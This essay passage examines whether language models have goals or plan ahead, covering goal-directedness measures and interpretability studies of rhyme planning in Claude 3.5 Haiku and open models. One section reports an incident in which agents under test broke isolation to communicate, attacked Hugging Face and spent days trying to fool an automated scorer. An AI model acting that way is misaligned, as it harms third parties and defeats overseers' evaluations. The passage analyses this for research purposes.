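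The goal-directed reading of the couplet relies on the representational standard, which requires an internal state that represents an outcome and helps select the steps towards it. Fairly simple machinery can meet this standard, such as a state for "rabbit" that makes some of the words leading up to it more likely, but a system that reaches the same outcomes through a stock of fixed responses does not.

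The optimising standard requires a system to search through several options, score them by a criterion it represents internally, and choose one that scores well. In 2019, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained network that does this. The training algorithm is already an optimiser, since it searches for good weights, and a mesa-optimizer is a second optimiser produced by the first. Hubinger and colleagues worried that the criterion inside the network might differ from the one used in training. A chess program that looks through possible moves and scores the resulting positions is an optimiser. A language model that goes straight from "grab it" to "rabbit" by association, and then picks words to fit, meets only the representational standard. To meet the optimising standard, it would have to compare "rabbit" with alternatives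 such as "habit" and choose by some measure of which makes the better line.

When one person says that language models obviously have goals and another says they obviously don't, both may be right. The first may mean that assuming a goal helps predict what a model does, and the second that nobody has found a search inside the network.

### Tendencies, reflexes, represented words and plans

A tendency can look like a goal but is weaker, because it is just a pattern in what a system does. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's traits this way, as scores on a set of prompts and responses, and deliberately leaves out internal states. A model that answers 90% of questions truthfully has a tendency towards truth. It might aim to be truthful, or it might have learned from mostly truthful text.

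A reflex or habit is a response that a situation triggers automatically. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) borrow psychology's contrast between goal-directed behaviour, which selects actions by their outcomes, and habits, which change little when the outcome is no longer worth having. The two may look the same, and one way to tell them apart is a devaluation test. An experimenter teaches a rat to press a lever for food, then feeds it until it no longer wants any. If the rat keeps pressing the lever, it was acting out of habit.

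A model represents a future word when information about that word is already present at an earlier position. The representation is part of a plan only if it also affects the steps leading to that word. The goal is what the plan is for, and it can stay the same when the plan changes. If a model drops "rabbit" halfway through the line and ends on "habit" instead, the plan has changed but the goal of finishing with a rhyme may not have. Finding one planned word is therefore weaker evidence for a goal of rhyming than for a plan, and it is hardly any evidence for aims that last from one conversation to the next.

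### Four hard cases

These definitions should give sensible answers about systems that we already understand, so it is worth trying them on some simple ones.

A thermostat set to 20°C turns the heating on below that temperature and off above it. We can predict this perfectly by supposing that the thermostat "wants" the room at 20°C, but a description of the switch predicts it just as well and is just as short. The representational standard doesn't exclude the thermostat as easily, because the dial setting stands for a temperature and turning the dial changes what the thermostat does. Requiring a goal to select among several means would exclude it, since it has only one, but would make the boundary a matter of degree. The optimising standard clearly excludes the thermostat, because the thermostat compares one reading with one setting and never compares options.

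The next two cases come from *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. The first is a model that always outputs the same token, such as "the". Anyone can predict its next hundred tokens, and a probe would score perfectly. Saying that the model aims to write "the" adds nothing to saying that it always writes "the".

The other is a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. When it has reached 4, a probe could probably predict the 10, because 10 is easy to work out from 4. But the model only needs to add two at each step, and no state for 10 has to influence the 6 or the 8. One could check by replacing the 6 in the text with a 7. A model that adds two will continue with 9 and 11 and never reach 10, whereas a model that was aiming for 10 should find a way back to it.

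The last case is harder because the represented word does affect what the model writes. Given "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" after "is". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* does not call this planning in the full sense unless the "Austin" representation also helped produce "is". It probably did not, because "is" is a likely next word whatever the capital is. A model that writes "She peeled an" because it already represents "orange" would meet this condition, since the later word helped determine the earlier "an".

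A person can intend to say a word without arranging the words before it. For example, someone who knows the answer and says "is" on the way to "Austin" seems to intend to say "Austin". This may make the definition of a plan look too strict, but the example meets only half of it. An early state causes a later word, but doesn't arrange the words that lead up to it.

| Case | Interpretive | Representational | Optimising |
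|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, with little gain in prediction | Borderline | No |
| Always one token | Only trivially | No | No |
| 0, 2, 4, 6 | Only trivially | No | No |
| "Austin" while writing "is" | Yes, as aiming to name the capital | Partly: the state causes the last word but selects no step | Nothing suggests a search |

All four cases meet the interpretive standard to some extent, so its defenders need to add that attributing a goal must predict behavior better than a simpler description would. The other two standards depend on what happens between input and output, so they require a different kind of evidence.

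### Why behaviour fits more than one reading

If a table listed a model's reply to every possible conversation, a program that looked up its replies there would behave exactly like the model but contain no plan. Nobody could build the whole table, but a model that has memorised many familiar exchanges has something like a piece of it.

Behaviour is also a poor guide to which goal a system has. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises the safety concern that a system with the wrong internal objective might still act helpfully, because helpfulness serves that objective too. The paper describes the evidence for deliberate "scheming" by AI systems as limited, often anecdotal, and hard to interpret without clear hypotheses, controls or some grounding in the mechanism.

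An incident in July 2026 produced an unusually rich record of behaviour. OpenAI was testing its agents, language models that act on their own over many steps, on a benchmark of hacking tasks, many of which turned out to be impossible. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR concluded that the agents seemed to want information about how the automated scorer worked more than they wanted the answers.

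The case for a goal-directed reading is strong here. The agents had already worked out what the correct answers should look like, but they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer because they believed it would also read their transcripts and fail anyone who had obtained an answer by the wrong route. OpenAI had not switched on any such check. This otherwise pointless work makes sense if we suppose that the agents wanted to pass and had this one false belief. The intentional stance would lead us to expect behaviour that follows the agents' beliefs in this way.

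A deflationist can explain the same record differently. Once the agents found the message board, they were reading a stream of requests and assignments from other agents. One researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate with others in certain cases. METR accepts that this could explain why they joined in, but METR did not investigate it. If a model has learned to help when a colleague asks, it can join in without having any aim of its own concerning the scorer.

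Even people who accept that the agents had goals could disagree about which ones. Some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the group, which suggests a goal of helping the group. But some of them believed they had already spoiled their own chances and so had little to lose. An agent that cared only about its own score might have taken the same risk in that position.

The agents often state a motive in their written reasoning. This is better evidence than an explanation a model makes up afterwards, because the model's written reasoning is part of its input when it takes the next step. Where an agent wrote out a plan and then followed it, the text contained a plan, but that doesn't show whether a state inside the network also represented the aim.

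The investigators also relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and found that these readers often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent under review. This could easily make the behaviour look more purposeful than it was. The obvious control would be to rerun the original agents, tell some of them how the scorer really works, and see whether they stop pursuing Hugging Face, but METR could not query the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. For now, the incident is good evidence that these agents meet the interpretive standard, but weak evidence about whether they meet the other two.

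Ward and colleagues used a controlled version of this idea in 2024. They count a model as intending an outcome if it changes its response once the outcome is guaranteed anyway. For example, a user reports a heart attack and the model tells them to call an ambulance. If the user adds that an ambulance is already on its way, a model that intended to get one called should suggest something else, such as taking aspirin. They used GPT-4 to write multiple-choice questions of this kind and counted how often a model chose a helpful option and then switched to a different helpful option. Larger models did better, and the best ones at the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, scored almost perfectly.

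This is another form of the devaluation test. Passing it is evidence against a simple reflex, but much weaker evidence against skilled text prediction. In human writing, people rarely advise calling an ambulance that is already on its way, so a good predictor would also change its answer.

### Two measures of goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, equally likely to be the left or the right, and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. MEG measures how much supposing that the mouse wants cheese helps us predict its moves.

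We need to know what a cheese-seeking mouse would do, allowing for mistakes. Give the mouse a utility U of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, and let it choose each action with probability

π_β(action) = exp(β × U(action)) / Σ exp(β × U(any available action))

The parameter β says how reliably the mouse goes after what it wants. At β = 0 it moves at random, and as β grows it always goes for the cheese. MEG takes the β that best fits the real behaviour and compares the fit with random guessing:

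MEG = max over β of the average of [log π_β(action taken) − log(1 / number of actions)]

For this mouse, the best β is log 2, about 0.69, which gives the cheese a probability of 0.8. The average log-probability of its moves is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing scores log ½ = −0.69, so the MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. (So would a mouse that always avoided it, because the measure doesn't distinguish between seeking an outcome and shunning it.)

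MEG also measures evidence. A score of 0.19 means that each move favours the cheese-seeking hypothesis over the random one by an average factor of exp(0.19), about 1.2, so ten moves favour it by a factor of about 7. By the same arithmetic, a thermostat that always makes the better of its two choices gets 0.69 per decision. But nobody in the dispute about language models thinks they choose words at random. A mouse that wants cheese has to be distinguished from one that walks towards the smell out of habit, and if the two make the same moves, no number of moves will tell them apart.

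MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a grid world of 4 by 10 squares, where an agent has to reach a goal square without being blown over a cliff. As hoped, the agent's MEG fell towards zero as they made more of its moves random. In a second experiment, they kept the agent optimal but enlarged the goal region. The score for that goal fell again, because more ways of behaving would now do well, so success was weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing it. When the procedure could choose any goal that fitted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so seemed to be aiming at those in particular.

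The result depends heavily on what counts as a goal. If goals can be about a system's own actions, any system that behaves in a fixed way gets the top score, so the model that always writes "the" counts as maximally directed towards writing "the". MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring effects outside the system, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. They acknowledge that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would not be very insightful. They suggest that working out a network's algorithm might reveal its goals more reliably, but in 2024 they thought this approach was still at an early stage.

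Everitt and colleagues ask something different. Given that a model has received a goal in its instructions, how much of its ability does it use to reach it? They define

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of ability − random performance)

A score of 1 means that the model did as well as its abilities allow, so even a weak model can be fully goal-directed.

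The tasks involve stacking blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of about 10%, so repeated measurements give a better estimate. Everitt and colleagues tested the model's measuring skill in a separate task that only required it to estimate one block's height. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured that well while building. Two random blocks reach 15 cm on average. If the simulated height is 17 cm and the model actually reaches 16 cm (both figures are invented), its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5.

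Other tasks involved splitting the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. The harder versions replaced one action in five at random and sometimes interrupted the task with random Wikipedia text. Most of the models, which date from early 2025 or before, scored below 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1. Models often took too few measurements when measuring was part of a larger task, and encouragement in the prompt helped only somewhat.

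Both readings can explain these results. The models may have had the goal but pursued it half-heartedly, or the words "estimate the height" may have triggered careful measuring while the words "build a tower" did not. Everitt and colleagues point out a similar difficulty with another of their measures, which counts how often a model repeats a measurement. A high count might reflect persistence, or the model might be stuck in a loop, producing the same output.

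### A test for beliefs

Predicting a system's behavior from its goals also requires some idea of what it believes. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether ascribing beliefs to a language model predicts its answers. They adopted the interpretive standard for the test without claiming that it is the correct account of belief.

Nine models judged 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. For each case, the model received 16 separate questions. Three were about how likely the event was, in different formats, and thirteen required a decision.

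Most of the decisions came in matched sets. For example, a model might be told to screen a patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%, offered a bet that wins 4 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 if not, or asked whether to screen when missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one. These are the same decision for an agent that maximises its expected score. It should say yes to all three if it thinks the probability is 30%, and no to all three if it thinks the probability is 10%.

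Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 answers with a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's supposed degree of belief. Their formula for a yes-or-no decision j was

log-odds of "yes" = α_j + β_j × log-odds of z

where β_j must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. This restriction matters because, with a complicated enough formula, one number could encode any behaviour at all. They fitted the formula on some cases, and on new cases estimated z from the probability questions alone and used it to predict the decisions. They also did the reverse.

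For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80 to 95% of pairs of answers correctly, where guessing would get 50%. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. The belief score also predicted the strongest models' decisions in kinds of questions and areas not used in the fitting. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one, or a more flexible formula, made almost no difference. A single stated probability from the best models had more than 90% of the predictive power of all their other answers combined. The weaker models were often less willing to say "yes" to a bet than to the same decision in another form. This inconsistency had largely disappeared in the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra.

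This is good evidence that capable models meet the interpretive standard for belief on questions of this kind, and it weakens the claim that their answers are unconnected responses to particular wordings. But a simple risk calculator for kidney disease, which computes one number and compares it with a threshold, would pass the kidney test perfectly. The prompts also told the models to reason in writing before answering, so the consistency may come from working out a similar probability in writing each time. In a further experiment on two of the models, Smolin and Wilder sampled several pieces of reasoning about the same case and asked for several probabilities after each. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning the model had written. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether belief requires a particular kind of internal state, and accept that a sceptic could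 grant all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

### What the readings predict, and how much a result should count

If an early "rabbit" state belongs to a plan, replacing it with a state for another word should change both the ending of the line and the words before it. If the state is a by-product, the replacement should leave the line unchanged. The "Austin" case adds a third possible result, in which only the last word changes.

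Researchers can also block the usual route, for instance by forcing the model to begin the line with a word it would not have produced. A model with a goal should then find another way to the same ending more often than a model that improvises, which will continue to wherever the new word usually leads. An optimiser should also have its options present in the network before it selects one, each with some kind of score, and changing the criterion should change which option is selected. Replacing one planned word cannot show this, because a model that does no search could pass that test.

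Results are rarely all-or-nothing, so it helps to ask how probable a finding would be on each reading. Bayes' rule gives the effect on the odds:

new odds = old odds × P(finding | goal-directed) / P(finding | deflationary)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a probe finds information about the rhyme word at the line break. To use invented numbers, someone who thinks the model plans might have given this finding a probability of 0.9. Someone who thinks it improvises might still have given it 0.6, because the sound of the first line already narrows down the ending. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. A person who was 50% confident that the model plans should move to 60%, and a person who was 20% confident should move to about 27%. These shifts are small because both readings predict the finding.

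Finding nothing with the same probe would have been stronger evidence than finding something. The probability of finding nothing is 0.1 on the goal-directed reading and 0.4 on the deflationary one. That ratio of 0.25 would lower someone's probability for the goal-directed reading from 50% to 20%.

Now suppose replacing the state changes both the last word and the words leading up to it. On the goal-directed reading, this result might have a probability of only 0.6, since the tools are imperfect and the intervention could easily fail. If its probability on the deflationary reading is 0.05, the likelihood ratio is 12, and someone who started at even odds should now be about 92% confident in the goal-directed reading. The result is much stronger evidence than the probe's success, even though it was less certain in advance.

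The figure of 0.05 needs justification, though. If researchers try many layers and strengths and report the setting that works best, a striking result becomes more likely on either reading. Raising the 0.05 to 0.2 would reduce the ratio to 3 if the 0.6 stayed the same. Multiplying the ratios from repeated findings is valid only if the findings are independent. Ten probe results with a ratio of 1.5 each would multiply the odds by about 58, but if all ten come from one probe that actually detects the sound of the first line, they provide little more evidence than a single result.

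## How Claude 3.5 Haiku settles on a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to improvise the rabbit couplet, and they set out to show that it did not plan. The second line has to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense after a sentence about a carrot. A model could meet both demands at the last moment, by writing "His hunger was like a starving" and only then choosing a word that fits. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a shorter account for general readers, describes the circuit the group expected to find. One path would promote words that made sense, a parallel path would promote words that rhymed, and the model would choose "rabbit" because both paths promoted it.

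People speculated about this before anyone could check. The LessWrong post *anticipation in llms* asks whether GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, anticipates its rhymes or just makes sophisticated guesses at the next word. Its author doubts that such guesses could produce really good poetry, because the words have to fit both the theme and the rhyme, but is also unsure whether language models can write such poetry. The rabbit couplet is not really good poetry, so this argument doesn't show how Haiku wrote it.

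### Two candidate words at the line break

The prompt was "A rhyming couplet:", followed by the line about the carrot and a line break. After the model had written the second line, the researchers computed an attribution graph for its last word, "rabbit", to trace what had raised that word's probability. An important group of features was active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. If the model had been improvising, the important features should mostly have been near the end of that line, around "starving".

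The route in the graph begins at the "it" of "grab it". Features there activate features for rhymes in "eet", "it" and "et", which activate features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". Arrows lead from these to features at the end of the second line that push the output towards "rabbit". The full graph is messier and also contains features for parts of the candidate words, including some for words with the "ab" sound of "grab".

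So far this is only a hypothesis about a future word that the model represents. To test whether "rabbit" was part of a plan, the researchers had to change that representation and see what happened to the rest of the line.

### Changing the ending in advance

When researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku wrote a different line, ending in "habit", that still rhymed and made sense. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), which uses this couplet to introduce its own definition of planning, gives the new ending as "a powerful habit".

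Suppression pushes the model away from "rabbit", so it is not very surprising that the line stopped ending in that word. The change in the earlier words is harder to explain this way.

The group computed a separate attribution graph for one of those earlier words, "like". The same "rabbit" features appear in this graph, where they activate features that usually come on before comparisons such as "like a", and these promote "like". When the group suppressed "rabbit", the model replaced "like" with a transition that suited "habit". So the model's representation of the line's ending influenced an earlier word in the line, an effect that the "Austin" example in the previous section lacked.

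*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* uses a more demanding definition of planning, in which the future word must influence *all* the tokens leading up to it. The graph for "like" covers one of those tokens, and some of the others need little planning, such as "a", which is easy to guess after "like". The requirement seems too strict, because even when a person plans a sentence carefully, grammar determines many of the words.

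In another experiment, the group intervened at one token position at a time, suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and adding a "green" feature from a different poem. They then measured the probability of a different final word. The intervention worked only at the line break.

If the "green" feature simply pushed the model to output "green", it should have the most effect just before the final word, where it can act on the output directly. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) found this pattern in small open models, where even random directions had most of their effect at the last position. In Haiku, the effect came from several words earlier, which suggests that attention carries the ending from the line break to later positions. The feature also responds to "green" in many kinds of text, including misspellings, so it represents the word itself. It seems to work as an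 ending only because it is active at the line break of a couplet.

The group then let the model rewrite the whole second line after each intervention and drew 500 samples each time to estimate how likely each final word was. The structure of the line changed to suit the new ending. Finally, they injected "rabbit" or "green" at the planning site in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases.

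Some of these lines are quite good. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". The injected word comes at the end, and the words before it lead up to it. By contrast, when Jacopin steered his small models at the line break, they mostly just began the line with the injected word.

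In other lines, the model did less to prepare for the final word. It continued a poem about a bot named Claude with "Who loved to chat like a rabbit". This makes little sense, but "like a" lets a line end on almost any animal. One of the lines published under "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", so the feature may represent some of the word's meaning as well as the word itself. The group chose which examples to show, and the failures may look different.

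### How far the result reaches

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that their transcoder may have no feature for some planned words, or that Haiku may not always plan. Their result is compatible with very different rates of planning. Assuming no false positives, Haiku would have planned in about 62% of the poems if the transcoder detected 80% of its plans, and in all of them if it detected only 50%.

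The 70% success rate doesn't fill this gap, because it measures how often Haiku uses an ending that researchers have placed at the line break. A model could in principle respond well to injected endings while rarely forming its own.

The couplet is also a selected example, taken from the roughly one-quarter of prompts for which the group's graphs gave satisfying insight. It can show that Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme in advance, but not whether it usually does so, let alone whether it plans the ends of paragraphs or arguments in a similar way.

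One known weakness of the replacement model is that it may take fewer steps than Haiku does. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows how this can happen in a toy network whose workings were fully known. Cross-layer transcoders turned a computation with several successive steps into a sum of one-step shortcuts, so they produced the correct output without reproducing the network's steps. The usual training penalty for having many active features could encourage this.

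That is a good reason to doubt the details of how Haiku gets from "it" through the rhyming sounds to "rabbit". It casts less doubt on the claim that the state at the line break influences the next line, because the group tested this by changing the activity in Haiku itself and reading what it wrote.

Jacopin points out that the experiment with moving positions covers a single poem, and that Lindsey and colleagues report neither how strongly they steered nor how probable the new ending was without steering. The missing probability hardly matters for "green" after a line ending in "light", since it must have been close to zero. The missing strength matters more, because the best setting varied 25-fold between set-ups in Jacopin's own experiments, and very strong steering may produce behaviour that has little to do with how the model normally works.

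Outsiders can't easily settle this, because both Haiku and the transcoder are proprietary. According to Jacopin, nobody outside Anthropic had checked the whole experiment as of September 2026. Results from open models are mixed. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that larger models carry readable information about the rhyme at the line break, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* finds little planning in the couplets of Qwen-3 models, and Jacopin did not recover the line-break effect in small models. The original study is somewhat more credible because the group was looking for the opposite result.

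### A good predictor may have to guess the ending

Even if the interventions did what Lindsey and colleagues think they did, a deflationist can still ask why this should count against describing the model as a text predictor. If the next word of a poem depends on how the line will end, guessing the ending first is a good way to predict the next word.

Probability theory has a standard formula for this:

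p(next word | text so far) = Σ over endings of p(ending | text so far) × p(next word | text so far, ending)

To predict the next word, one estimates its probability given each possible line ending, then averages these probabilities, giving more weight to the likelier endings.

Take the point where the model has written "His hunger was". The numbers below are invented.

| Ending | Probability of the ending | The same, with "rabbit" suppressed | Probability of "like" given this ending | Probability of "a" given this ending |
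|---|---|---|---|---|
| "rabbit" | 0.60 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| "habit" | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Any other word | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Before the intervention, the probability of "like" is

0.60 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.325

and the probability of "a" is 0.23 by the same sum. The model prefers "like" and is on its way to "like a starving rabbit".

Now suppress "rabbit" completely and let the other endings share its probability in proportion. The probability of "like" becomes

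0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.0625

while that of "a" rises to 0.50. The model writes "a" and is on its way to "a powerful habit". Nothing in this calculation goes beyond predicting text, yet it reproduces the main result of the experiment, including the change in the middle of the line.

The experiment was still informative because it found something inside Haiku that seems to correspond to the column of endings. It is there before the line begins, and when researchers change it, the next words change in the direction that the formula requires. The formula alone doesn't imply this. It is a theorem, so it holds for every system that writes couplets, including one that improvises. We could let an improviser finish the line ten thousand times, count how often each ending followed each early word, and fill in a table like the one above. The table would be accurate even if nothing inside the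 improviser corresponded to the column of endings.

A finished line is poor evidence of planning, because its start can suit its end even if the model planned nothing. With the same numbers, the probability that the line will end in "rabbit" rises from 0.60 to about 0.92 (0.30 / 0.325) once the model has written "like". An early word makes some endings much more likely than others, whatever the reason for choosing it. *anticipation in llms* describes this kind of drift, in which a model that has written some words that often come before "you" becomes more likely to write others, and then to use "you" as the rhyme.

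Pure improvisation clearly does not explain this couplet, so the narrow deflationary claim at the end of the second section fails here too. A state specifically for "rabbit" was active at the line break, and suppressing it also affected the word "like".

The odds should move less if the interventions could easily have misled the researchers. The invented figures in the previous section gave a likelihood ratio of 12 for a result of this kind, or 3 if the researchers had a lot of freedom to choose their settings. Here 12 seems closer, and may even be too low. Someone who tried enough settings could probably change the ending of one poem, but it would be much harder to get coherent lines ending in the chosen word in most of 25 randomly selected poems.

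A broader deflationary reading is still possible, in which Haiku predicts text and guesses the line's ending as part of doing so. But anyone who holds this reading has accepted that Haiku has the kind of internal state that the representational standard for having a goal requires. They may still prefer to call that state a prediction, and so far the experiment gives them no reason not to.

### Forecasting an ending or choosing one

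Lindsey and colleagues write that the model "is not simply predicting its own future output". They think it considers several alternatives, and that nudging it towards one affects what it does.

The nudging does rule out an idle forecast, one that is present in the network but that nothing later uses.

The alternatives, "rabbit" and "habit", are weaker evidence that the model does more than predict. Forecasting under uncertainty requires keeping several possibilities open, and the formula above has a term for each ending, so we should expect both words to be active in a system that only predicts. To do more than predict, the model would have to compare the two by some standard, such as which one makes the better line. Neither the graph nor the interventions point to such a comparison, and "rabbit" may simply have received more input than "habit".

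Haiku may commit to one ending before it writes the line, or it may keep several open. Suppose "rabbit" and "habit" are equally likely endings. The next word is "just" with probability 0.40 for either ending ("just like a rabbit", "just a habit"), and "like" with probability 0.50 for "rabbit" and 0.05 for "habit". A model that averages over the endings gives "just" 0.40 and "like" 0.275, so it writes "just", which still allows both endings. A model that has already chosen "rabbit" writes "like". Suppressing "rabbit" can't show which kind of model Haiku is, because both kinds would shift towards "habit".

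Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku holds several possible rhymes in parallel, each with its own features, which sounds more like averaging than commitment. They doubt that this could work for complex plans, since a model can't have a feature for every possible plan. They leave open how features might combine into a larger plan.

An online review of the paper by Lindsey and colleagues raises a different doubt. It suggests that the word "carrot" probably pulled the model towards "rabbit" and away from "habit", because carrots and rabbits are so closely associated. This is plausible, but by itself it doesn't count against planning, because a plan has to get its content from somewhere. Anthropic's own account describes the model as thinking of words that both rhyme and fit the topic.

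The doubt would be more serious if "rabbit" were active at the line break only because of "carrot", and not because of the rhyme. The state might then represent the line's topic instead of its ending. This is somewhat plausible, since Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier work in which line breaks between paragraphs contained information about the topics of later paragraphs. A line about rabbits would also contain different words from a line about habits.

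Several details count against the idea that "rabbit" was just an echo of "carrot". "Habit", which has nothing to do with carrots, was active too. In the graph, both words received their input from features for the rhyming sound. And in the 25 poems, the injected word usually appeared at the end of the line, whereas a topic could appear anywhere in it. Two small changes to the prompt would test the idea more directly. One is to replace the carrot with something neutral, such as a jacket, and see whether "rabbit" becomes less active relative to "habit". The other is to keep the carrot but change the rhyme, ending the first line in "had to take it", and see whether "rabbit" is still active at the line break.

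The "green" lines are the hardest to classify. "Green" does not rhyme with "light" or "fall", and hardly any poet would end those couplets with it, so it is a poor prediction of the final word. The model still wrote sensible lines leading to it. In this respect the state at the line break works more like an instruction than a forecast, because it affects what the model writes. A deflationist can fairly reply that when researchers force the probability of "green" close to 1 in the formula, the words leading up to it become likely too, so the model is still only predicting, but from a corrupted guess.

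The same lines count against crediting Haiku with a lasting aim of making the couplet rhyme. The first line was still in the text, so at every step the model could in principle have detected that "green" would not rhyme and switched back to a word that did. In most cases it still ended the line with "green". The injection may simply have been too strong for any correction to succeed, and the missing steering strengths would help to settle this. The injection failed in about 30% of cases. In some of these the model might have returned to the rhyme despite the injection, or the injection might just have had no effect.

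After the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model still wrote a rhyming line ending in "habit", but "habit" was already active as the other candidate, so the model didn't need to search for a new rhyme. If the model aims to rhyme, it should also find a third rhyme, such as "nab it", when both words are suppressed and no replacement is injected.

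## Whether other models plan, and why the studies disagree

Several research groups have looked for planned words in models that anyone can download, mainly Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. (In a name like Gemma-3-27B, the last number gives the size in billions of weights.) Their conclusions seem to conflict. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found planning in all 23 models they tested and call it a universal mechanism. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* reports that a small Gemma model improvises the couplet that Haiku planned. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* finds little planning in the couplets of Qwen-3 models, and in *Where's the Plan?* only one of fourteen models relies on a rhyme stored at the line break. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies counted different things as a plan and looked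 for it in different places.

### Preparing for a later word and planning for it

Earlier research mostly asked whether models prepare for later tokens. Wu, Morris and Levine distinguished pre-caching, which serves only later tokens, from breadcrumbs, which also help with the next one. Neither is equivalent to planning. Their network that stored sines prepared for later answers, but it had no influence on which numbers came next, so it could not plan them. A model that writes "an" because it already represents "accountant" is planning on a small scale. Yet that representation helps with the very next token, so it could be a breadcrumb, and a myopic network could in principle learn it.

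Other researchers trained probes to predict a model's future words from its activations, and some treated a probe's success as evidence of planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* tests this inference by giving models the first sentence of a children's story and asking for a second sentence that introduces a new animal. A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted which of four common animals would appear, with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 for Llama-3-8B (1 is perfect).

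They then used activation patching, replacing the last-token activity at every layer with activity recorded from a story that had led to a different animal. If the model had settled on its animal at that position, it should have switched to the other story's animal. It did so less than 10% of the time, and in over 70% of cases the animal stayed the same. The probe had probably picked up something about the story that tends to go with certain animals. The words before the animal were not tailored to it either. One model wrote about "a small, curious fox", but those adjectives fit many other animals.

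### What each study counts as a plan

Maar and colleagues and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* use nearly the same two-part definition of planning. In forward planning, an early representation causes a later word. In backward planning, the same representation leads the model to write words that suit that later word. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* requires the representation to stand for a specific token or concept, whereas Maar and colleagues accept any property of the later word, including its sound.

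*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* turns the idea into a procedure with two checks on each feature:

- Future-token encoding: the feature must point towards the future word. The researchers convert the feature's direction into token scores, as the model does with its final vector, and the word has to be among the highest-scoring tokens.
- Precursor influence: subtracting the feature at an earlier position must change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the future word from the output.

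The second check is easier to satisfy than the paper's informal definition, which requires an influence on all the tokens in between. The researchers also assign no label when the future word is already in the prompt, since the model may just be reading it there, or when steering makes the output nonsensical.

*Where's the Plan?* examines more narrowly where a model stores information about the rhyme and whether it uses the information from that location. It does not test whether the middle of the line suits its ending, so even its positive result is compatible with improvisation.

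| Study | Models | Target | Where the researchers intervened | Test of the words in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Detecting and Characterizing Planning* | Gemma-2-2B, two versions | A specific token absent from the prompt | Wherever a candidate feature was active | At least one must change |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | A rhyme sound, or the noun that answers a question | Last word of the first line, line break, or end of the question | They must make the target more likely |
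| *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | A specific word, or a rhyme sound in couplets | End of the prompt or of the first line | They must suit the target |
| *Where's the Plan?* | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | A rhyme sound | Last word of the first line, or line break | None |

### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

The clearest positive results concern plans that reach only one word ahead. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* gave Qwen-3 models descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is" and recorded whether the next word was "a" or "an". The 0.6B and 1.7B models always chose "a". Of the models whose circuits the paper studied, only the 14B one chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it.

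In the 14B model's attribution graph for this prompt, features for accounting are active at "is" and feed into features that promote "an". Setting such features to zero lowered the probability of "an" in cases where a model had correctly chosen it. Multiplying them by five sharply raised that probability in cases where a model had wrongly chosen "a", but multiplying random features did not help. Neither change had much effect on nouns that take "a", probably because the models write "a" by default.

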